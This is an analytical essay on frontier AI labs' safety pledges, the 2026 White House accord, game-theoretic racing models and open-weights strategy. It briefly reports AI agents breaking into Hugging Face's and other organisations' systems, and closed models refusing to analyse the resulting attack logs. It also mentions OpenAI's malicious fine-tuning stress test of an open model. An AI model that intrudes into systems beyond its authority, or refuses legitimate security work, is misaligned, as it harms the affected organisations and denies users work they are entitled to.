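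By this account, the old policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable, as with the filters against weapons misuse. The next level required protection against state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to do this without something close to a pause, possibly for years. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive. The policy also put "an enormous amount of pressure" on them to find that a model was below the threshold, because the opposite finding could have halted the company. Karnofsky felt that pressure but doesn't think staff made any unreasonable calls.

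Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would warn the world. If the evidence were ambiguous, Anthropic would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. A company in the lead can also propose a truce more credibly than one that has dropped out. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he can't define them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

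The main reply is that the pledge was supposed to withstand competitive pressure. A promise to pause unilaterally matters only when rivals keep going, since Anthropic would need no special promise if everyone stopped. Making the pause depend on rivals therefore removes the promise in the situation where it would be hardest to keep. Competition was also foreseeable, since METR had discussed it in 2023. In terms of the costly signals discussed earlier, Anthropic had appeared to bind itself but removed the constraint before it took effect.

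Every version of the policy had some exception for reckless rivals, and Anthropic could always revise the text. Defenders can therefore argue that the pledge never fully bound the company, but this also means it was weaker evidence from the start. Williams and Freund write that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Employees who joined because of the pledge, or officials who relaxed because of it, were relying on a weaker commitment than they had been led to believe.

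Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think being honest about constraints is better than leaving a promise in place that Anthropic would not follow, and they value the new reports. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

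The rewrite is weak evidence of whether Anthropic puts safety or leadership first, because a developer with either goal might drop a promise to pause on its own. Anthropic's next steps are better evidence, because if safety really requires collective action, a company that cares about safety should work hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund judged in early 2026 that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required. The draft bill that leaked in October, which would have stopped the regulator from setting safety standards, supports that judgment, while Amodei's calls for an industry-wide slowdown are evidence against it.

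Whatever Anthropic's motives, the episode should lower confidence in voluntary pause pledges generally. Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's short pause in the summer of 2026 is a partial counterexample.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises to the US government. President Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord's four-point plan is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

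*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

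The accord improves on the 2023 promises in one respect, by providing for an outside check. But the signatories did not define "robust", and the same wording covers both Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and companies that train frontier models. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures but can't do so without access to one another's controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

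| Promise | Evidence that would help to check it | How a company could comply in name only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | A list of the controls and the date each one started | Relabel existing practices |
| External auditor | The auditor's name, fee, access and main findings | Hire a lenient auditor or limit what it may examine |
| Board committee | Its members, their shareholdings and its response to each audit | Appoint insiders who receive the reports and do nothing |

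The committees will be the easiest part to check, since publicly traded American companies normally list their board committees in their annual filings. The audits matter most, and the government may not insist that they be published. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to release its own framework for vetting frontier models. The accord has no penalties, but a large developer could break California's SB 53 if it falsely told the public that an auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk.

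All six companies signed on the same day at the president's invitation, so later differences between them will be more informative than the signatures. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, which for this accord would be the end of March 2027. To show that the accord made a difference, a company would need to name a control it did not have in September 2026, or a product it changed or delayed because of an audit.

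## Competitive pressure or genuine preference

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that careless rivals would overtake it. Most frontier developers could explain most of their safety shortfalls the same way. They could say that they want to be more cautious but face a *competitive constraint*, a limit on their options that comes from what rivals do or may do. The other explanation is that they could be more cautious but would rather lead.

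Competitive pressure and a genuine preference for leading would both lead to a race, so we can't tell from the race alone which explanation is right. Developers who race because of pressure from rivals should welcome a rule that binds everyone, since it removes that pressure, while those who prefer leading will oppose the rule or try to weaken it.

### Three kinds of lab

Suppose two labs each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The invented payoffs below show how much three kinds of lab would value each outcome.

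| Lab | Both careful | It alone is fast | It alone is careful | Both fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type A, the cautious lab | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Type B, the opportunist | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Type C, the racer | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The opportunist would most like to go fast while everyone else is careful, but it would still rather everyone be careful than everyone race. The racer would rather everyone race, perhaps because it expects to win or doubts the danger.

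If a lab expects its rival to go fast, being careful gives it a payoff of 0. Going fast gives a payoff of 1 to a cautious lab or an opportunist and 3 to a racer, so all three types go fast.

A binding rule on both labs would make them both take care instead of racing. The cautious lab's payoff would rise from 1 to 4 and the opportunist's from 1 to 3, while the racer's would fall from 3 to 2.

Without enforcement, only the cautious lab stays careful when its rival does, because it gets 4 by staying careful and 3 by speeding up. The opportunist would speed up to get 4 instead of 3, and the racer to get 4 instead of 2.

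The cautious lab's decision therefore depends on trust. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care is worth 4p on average and speed is worth 3p + (1 − p). Care is at least as good when

4p ≥ 3p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 1/2.

Two cautious labs can end up racing because each thinks the other is less than 50% likely to be careful. More rivals make this more likely. If one fast rival is enough to spoil the outcome, a lab with three rivals that act independently needs each to be about 79% likely to be careful for the chance that all three are careful to be roughly 50% (0.79³ ≈ 0.5).

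Fear lowers the threshold for being careful. If v is the cautious lab's payoff when both go fast, the condition for being careful becomes p ≥ v/(1 + v). If an alarming accident cut v from 1 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, so the lab could become careful without trusting its rival any more than before.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry's position as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for the opportunist's game. In that game, each side does better by going fast whatever the other does, so reassurance about what the other will do won't help on its own, though it would help two cautious labs.

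### A race between many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival.

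Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

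The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams that find themselves weak or close to a rival have a reason to take risks. Ignorance of all capabilities is always safest in the model, but the other patterns have exceptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows them all. Extra teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5, the same enmity and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%,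 because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents public knowledge more favorably, because teams may compete less if they discover that they are far apart. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is likely to decide the race.

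Neither model allows for teams hiding their safety practices from each other, so neither is an argument against inspecting those practices. Enmity is a preference. A team without it would be just as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and would have no reason to risk a disaster to win. A developer that blames the competition is therefore also implying that it would mind a rival winning. That may be reasonable if the rival is reckless or authoritarian, but less so if it is a similar company.

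### Four tests

A lab with a clear lead loses less by being the only careful one. Suppose the lead raises the payoff for being the only careful lab from 0 to 2. Against a fast rival, the cautious lab and the opportunist would then slow down, because they would get 2 instead of 1, while the racer would keep going to get 3. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rivals know its lead Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1, where e is its enmity. With a lead of 0.3, it would choose 0.3 if its enmity were 1 and 0.6 if its enmity were 0.5. How much of its lead a developer gives up for safety is therefore a clue to how much it minds losing.

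Competitive pressure doesn't explain why a developer omits a safeguard that would take almost no time or money. The omission may reflect a preference, but it may also be a mistake. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that all the labs underinvest in alignment against their own interests, because safer models would sell better. If so, some safety shortfalls result from mistakes rather than from competitive pressure or preference.

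The cautious lab and the opportunist are likely to support an enforceable rule that binds everyone, and the racer is likely to oppose it. But a racer may praise a rule it expects to fail, so support for a rule's specific text is stronger evidence than support for the general idea.

**Verification.** This is the only one of the four tests that separates the cautious lab from the opportunist well. The cautious lab loses nothing by letting inspectors in before its rival does, and may persuade a cautious rival to slow down too. The opportunist wants its rival inspected but also wants to keep its own chance to cheat, so it will tend to wait until inspection is compulsory for all.

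### The calls to slow down in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries and companies would need to slow automated AI development together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reports.

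Andrew Trask estimated from LinkedIn employee counts that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. These figures are weak evidence of the companies' goals. Signing was easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, and the letter was vague enough for people with very different fears to sign it. Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean recent break-ins or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the signatures.

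In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. On September 12 he changed position. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both reasons concern danger, not the trustworthiness of rivals. In the game, greater danger is a fall in v, which would lead a cautious lab to slow down even without more trust. Amodei also argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

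The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

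Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella backed Amodei, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not.

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a second essay that rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and Brockman published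 their own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

Anthropic announced several steps of its own, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Amodei called them experiments, so the company could drop them without breaking a promise.

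- When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before putting the model to work on more capable successors. Safety and security teams can use it straight away.
- It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It is moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several senior capability leads. Dozens had already moved.
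- It paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse.

### What developers did

The lead test applies best to Anthropic. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had suggested that such a leader should let everyone else use its best model but not use that model for its own frontier research. The frontier would then stop advancing. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown, complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite.

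Anthropic's 14-day wait adopts a small part of that idea. If a new model makes research 20% faster, the company loses about three days of progress by waiting, compared with 12 to 18 days under the wait that Amodei wants in law. A cautious lab that could slow down only a little on its own might make this choice, but so might a company that wanted an example to show Congress without losing much progress. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as safety work.

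The six-week delay is more substantial. Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it gave up nearly half of that lead. Lotz reports that no incident prompted the delay, although Anthropic's models had earlier broken into other organisations' systems. The delay is some evidence against the view of the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who told Scientific American in June that Anthropic's talk of a pause was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

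Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, Parekh reports, so investors didn't treat the delay as a sacrifice. They may have expected fewer accidents or gentler regulation, or been relieved that the delay wasn't longer. If slowing down raises a company's value, even a company intent on racing might do it. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An extension while a rival was selling a stronger model would be much better evidence that Anthropic prefers caution.

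OpenAI's pauses in the summer and in September followed incidents involving its own models, so even a developer intent on racing would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop. On the other hand, OpenAI paused while Anthropic was earning more revenue, so it had less of a lead to give up. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote before the second pause that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and OpenAI's conduct that autumn was consistent with this.

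Nearly every developer has neglected some easy safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had not adopted practices already in use at their peers, and Google delayed publishing the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by three weeks. Both are hard to blame on competition. According to Parekh, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This suggests that a lot of fairly easy work had been waiting, though the company's newer models found many of the issues, so some of that work may not have been easy before.

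Anthropic moved a long way on enforceable rules in six weeks. Its leaked October draft would have overridden state laws on frontier safety and let evaluators certify themselves. The November outline calls for testing by the government or licensed evaluators, with the power to block training as well as releases. Amodei now wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Critics of the draft had asked for these changes. But the draft was proposed legal text and the essay is not, so Anthropic's next bill will be better evidence of its position.

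OpenAI's support for shared limits conflicts with its earlier lobbying for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Its leaders may have changed their minds after the Hugging Face break-in. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, but the company had lobbied and spent campaign money against binding rules. That record fits either a company racing its competitors or one that thinks the danger is small. The evidence for Google DeepMind consists mostly of endorsements.

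Anthropic has the strongest record on verification. It committed to embedded evaluators before any rival had to accept them, and Amodei reported in November that they had started work. In the game, a cautious lab would do this and an opportunist would not. The evidence is weaker if the evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish bad news. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI agreed to outside audits in the White House accord, but each can choose a lenient auditor, so an opportunist could sign as readily as a cautious lab.

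### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). On this view, Anthropic wants rules that protect its position. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same possibility. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them.

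The plan would do little to keep small companies out, because it applies only to developers at or near the frontier. Its effect on the leading developers would depend on how it was written. If the waiting period applied only to models that beat every existing one, it would delay whoever was ahead and help the others catch up, so a leader would have little competitive reason to seek it. Safety thresholds could instead favor a developer with Anthropic's experience, which might pass them easily while a rival with equally strong models had to stop. The tighter export controls that Amodei also wants would hold back Chinese competitors.

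The charge can also be true without settling the question of motive, since a cautious lab would support a good rule even if it happened to profit from it. Critics would have a stronger case if they could point to a clause that helps Anthropic and does nothing for safety, as they could with self-certified evaluators in the October draft. Karpf's objection that the head of a leading company shouldn't set the industry's pace applies even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

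### Can anyone but a profit-seeker stay at the frontier?

According to a more sweeping argument, a developer's values hardly matter. Only large technology companies and big investors can fund the training of frontier models. They want a return, and they would be reluctant to fund a lab that might withhold a finished model for reasons other than legal liability. A lab that puts safety above profit therefore loses its chips and staff to one that doesn't. The labs that remain either seek profit or act as if they did, regardless of their charters.

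The best example of competitive pressure is OpenAI in November 2023. When the board fired Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and the staff who wanted to follow, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. The competitive pressure argument also predicts that companies will abandon safety policies once these put them at a disadvantage, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Competitive pressure doesn't completely determine how labs act, because the surviving labs act differently, so their conduct can still reveal something about their values. Anthropic refused military contract terms that other companies accepted, and it kept biology safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against it. Investors also have less power over a company that can fund itself. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, on top of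 its large reserves, and the founders control most of the votes. But Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power limit its freedom, since it can't meet them without rapid growth.

The argument works better as a claim about limits. Funders and customers will tolerate a six-week delay, and may even reward it, but they probably won't tolerate a two-year one. Within those limits a developer's preferences still matter, and the lead test checks for them there. The argument gives a cautious lab another reason to want binding rules, because its investors can't punish it for obeying the law.

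### Developers who made the race

Developers who cite the pressure to race also chose to enter the race, and each new entrant adds to the pressure on the others. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2, enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. Amodei's theory is that a responsible leader pulls the rest of the industry upwards, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

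Amodei argues that Anthropic pulls other developers towards responsible practices more strongly than it adds to the competitive pressure on them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic's, which gives his argument some outside support. But they also later copied its retreat from unilateral pauses, or made one of their own. Judging whether Anthropic's entry reduced the danger overall would require knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without it.

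The decision to start an AI company is useful evidence because nobody forces a founder to make it. A founder who believes that others will build dangerous AI anyway, and that a careful competitor would help, can enter for the sake of safety. Someone who mainly wants to win would enter too, so the decision distinguishes these motives only when other evidence shows what the founder believed. Musk, for example, registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. He may have expected the pause to fail and thought he had to compete, but he would still have been choosing to add a competitor to a race he expected.

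A developer that helped create the pressure can still be under it today. Anthropic could not end the race now by leaving, but because it chose to enter, it owes more to the effort to get everyone to slow down. Soares draws the same conclusion. This greater obligation makes the tests of enforceable rules and verification more demanding for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI than they would be for a company that had no part in starting the race.

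## Promises to release model weights openly

A developer's position relative to its competitors may also affect whether it releases its models openly. Several developers have promised *open weights*, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call such models open source, although developers seldom publish the training data. A developer that believes in sharing will probably keep releasing weights whether it is ahead or behind, while one that uses openness to catch up will probably stop as it nears the lead.

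### What a company gains by giving a model away

People who have a model's weights can run it on their own machines, keep their data private and adapt the model to their work without needing the developer's permission. Hugging Face relied on this in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

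A developer that releases model weights openly gives up control and revenue. It can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can train the safeguards away. Other companies can also host the model and undercut the developer's own service.

The developer's loss of revenue depends on how much it was earning. In an invented example, customers value a leader's model at $12 per unit of use and a follower's at $9, and either model costs $2 per unit to run. While both are closed, the leader charges $10 and the follower $7, so customers gain $2 per unit from either. If the follower opens its model and competing hosts push the price down to $2.50, customers gain $6.50 per unit from it, and the leader must cut its price to $5.50 to keep them.

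| | Follower's model closed | Follower's model open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the follower's model | $7 | $2.50 |
| Highest price the leader can charge | $10 | $5.50 |
| Leader's profit on 90 units | $720 | $315 |
| Follower's profit on 10 units | $50 | About $0 |

The follower gives up $50 and costs the leader $405. If the leader had opened its own model instead, it would have lost nearly all of its $720.

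Hurting a rival doesn't earn the follower anything by itself, so it has to recover its $50 another way. A chipmaker or cloud company sells more when models are cheap. A company that uses AI in its own products saves money when outsiders make the model cheaper to run, and it avoids depending on a rival. Openness also attracts developers, who learn the company's tools, and researchers, who like outsiders to see their work. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that open releases helped Meta recruit.

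### Meta's changing case

In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, its strongest model, which it considered competitive with the best closed models. In a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg argued that openness would spread power more widely, make AI safer and keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed platform. He added that Meta could afford this because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), doubters thought that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model. Their explanation is compatible with Zuckerberg's statement about Meta's business model.

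In April 2024, Zuckerberg also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not release a model's weights openly if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. Meta's later caution therefore didn't break an unconditional promise.

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta then spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang. In July, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. On an earnings call the afternoon the letter was published, Zuckerberg gave investors a reason that was not in the letter. He said some models had become too big for most people to run,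 so releasing them might mainly help competitors.

Meta was further behind its rivals in July 2025 than a year earlier, so if openness were simply a way to catch up, Meta would have had reason to become more open. But a company that has just spent heavily trying to overtake its rivals may want to keep the results to itself.

The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed product in April 2026. AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops* reports that it ranked fourth on an independent index of model ability. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

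On August 10, Zuckerberg published an essay on superintelligence, and Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg told Axios that putting the technology "in everybody's hands" would empower individuals and provide checks and balances. Fortune (2026) adds that he presented open releases as an answer to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models were catching up with the best American models. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* reports that Glimmer scored slightly below a similar-sized model from China's Alibaba on an independent index, though Glimmer mostly came out ahead in Meta's own tests.

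Meta kept its August promise on October 15, nine weeks later, by releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta explained that "we want everyone to have access to the best models".

By then, however, Meta had a better model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. A closed model isn't necessarily secret, but Meta hasn't published performance data for Wonder either.

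Meta's licences are evidence of whom the company wants to keep out. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. The stronger Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, with what the company calls "limited commercial terms". Meta had restricted its models in a similar way since 2023, when the Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Safety can't explain such a rule, because it can stop a large competitor but won't deter a terrorist.

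### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit in December 2015. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world, but they did not promise to release every model.

Less than a month later, Sutskever privately wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it had a reason to pick this email. But the email is good evidence that while OpenAI's leaders were using openness to attract researchers, they already expected to become less open.

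OpenAI said publicly in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable prose, for fear of misuse. It released the weights that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI refused to disclose even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Competition better explains the secrecy about size, which is more useful to a rival than to a criminal.

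In January 2025, DeepSeek's open R1 model performed close to the level of OpenAI's best. Within two weeks, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that changing this was not its highest priority. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open models called gpt-oss. The larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid models. Two days later, OpenAI launched its flagship, GPT-5, as a closed product.

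OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice, the second time for more safety tests. Because anyone can retrain an open model, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this copy fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. The experiment is some evidence that OpenAI considered danger when deciding whether to release the model, since a developer that cared only about market share could have tested just the version it planned to release.

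OpenAI followed gpt-oss in October 2025 with open models for detecting harmful content. In July 2026, Axios still described OpenAI's models, like Google's, as mostly closed.

### Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers

Mistral, a French company, built its reputation in 2023 by releasing the weights of small models. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large as a closed model and ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models generally available through an API. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said sales would pay for research. Mistral had fallen well behind the leaders by December 2025, when it released the weights of Mistral Large 3 under the Apache licence. Kitson reports that it has since released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that competes with Chinese open models.

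Musk released the weights of xAI's first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, less than three weeks after he sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. In February 2025 he said that xAI would, as a general rule, open each model once its successor was fully out, and that Grok 2 would follow within a few months. xAI released the Grok 2 weights that August, when it was already selling Grok 4, so Grok 3 was also due under Musk's rule. A rule like this gives researchers something to study, but xAI gives up little because the rule applies only to models the company has replaced.

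DeepSeek has made the firmest commitment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company would not become closed-source, because secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and openness attracts talented people. Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so the company depended less on sales than most developers did. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, which can draw customers to its cloud business, but it kept the largest one, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025.

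Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that it matched the best closed American models on several benchmarks and cost a fraction as much to run. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes it as not quite as good. Masnick attributes Chinese openness to strategy, since offering a more open alternative may be the best way to win developers from American companies. Moonshot had another reason not to guard its sales closely, because it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new individual subscribers that month.

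In late 2026, Moonshot and Mistral offer their most prominent large models openly, while Meta keeps its best one closed. Meta says Muse Spark Open is stronger than any other open American model, including those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model.

### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3's success prompted talk in Washington of restricting Chinese models. Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models spread AI through the economy, increase competition and give customers more control. They conceded that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Masnick credits Nvidia with organising the letter, while Willison writes in *Open letters about AI development*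 (2026) that Microsoft shepherded it.

OpenAI and Google did not sign the open letter at first. Altman said that day that he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI, according to 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported that OpenAI had signed by July 25. IT之家's *AI开源公开信签署企业增至50家，包含谷歌、AMD等* (2026) listed Google among about 50 signatories by the next morning, Beijing time. Masnick thinks both companies reconsidered because coverage had come to focus on their absence. Willison counted 235 signatories by August 2, including Amazon.

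| Party | Commercial interest | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Every additional model creates demand for its chips; it plans to spend $26 billion on open models over five years | Led the letter |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing power for any model and wants to depend less on OpenAI | Led the letter |
| Meta | Earns most of its money from advertising; free models weaken rivals' subscriptions | Signed at once |
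| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Invest in start-ups that can't afford to train large models | Signed at once |
| Google | Sells closed models, but also cloud services | Signed within two days |
| OpenAI | Sells closed models; was preparing to sell shares | Signed within a day or so |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models; was preparing to sell shares | Did not sign |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This does not fit Meta well, because its Muse Spark model was still closed when it signed.

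Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software for programming its chips, and what Microsoft planned for Windows and Office. IT168 reports that other developers responded with long lists of projects that both companies had opened. Schrittwieser's question about motives is still fair, because Nvidia and Microsoft were recommending openness for a product that helps sell their own products, as one would expect from the pricing example.

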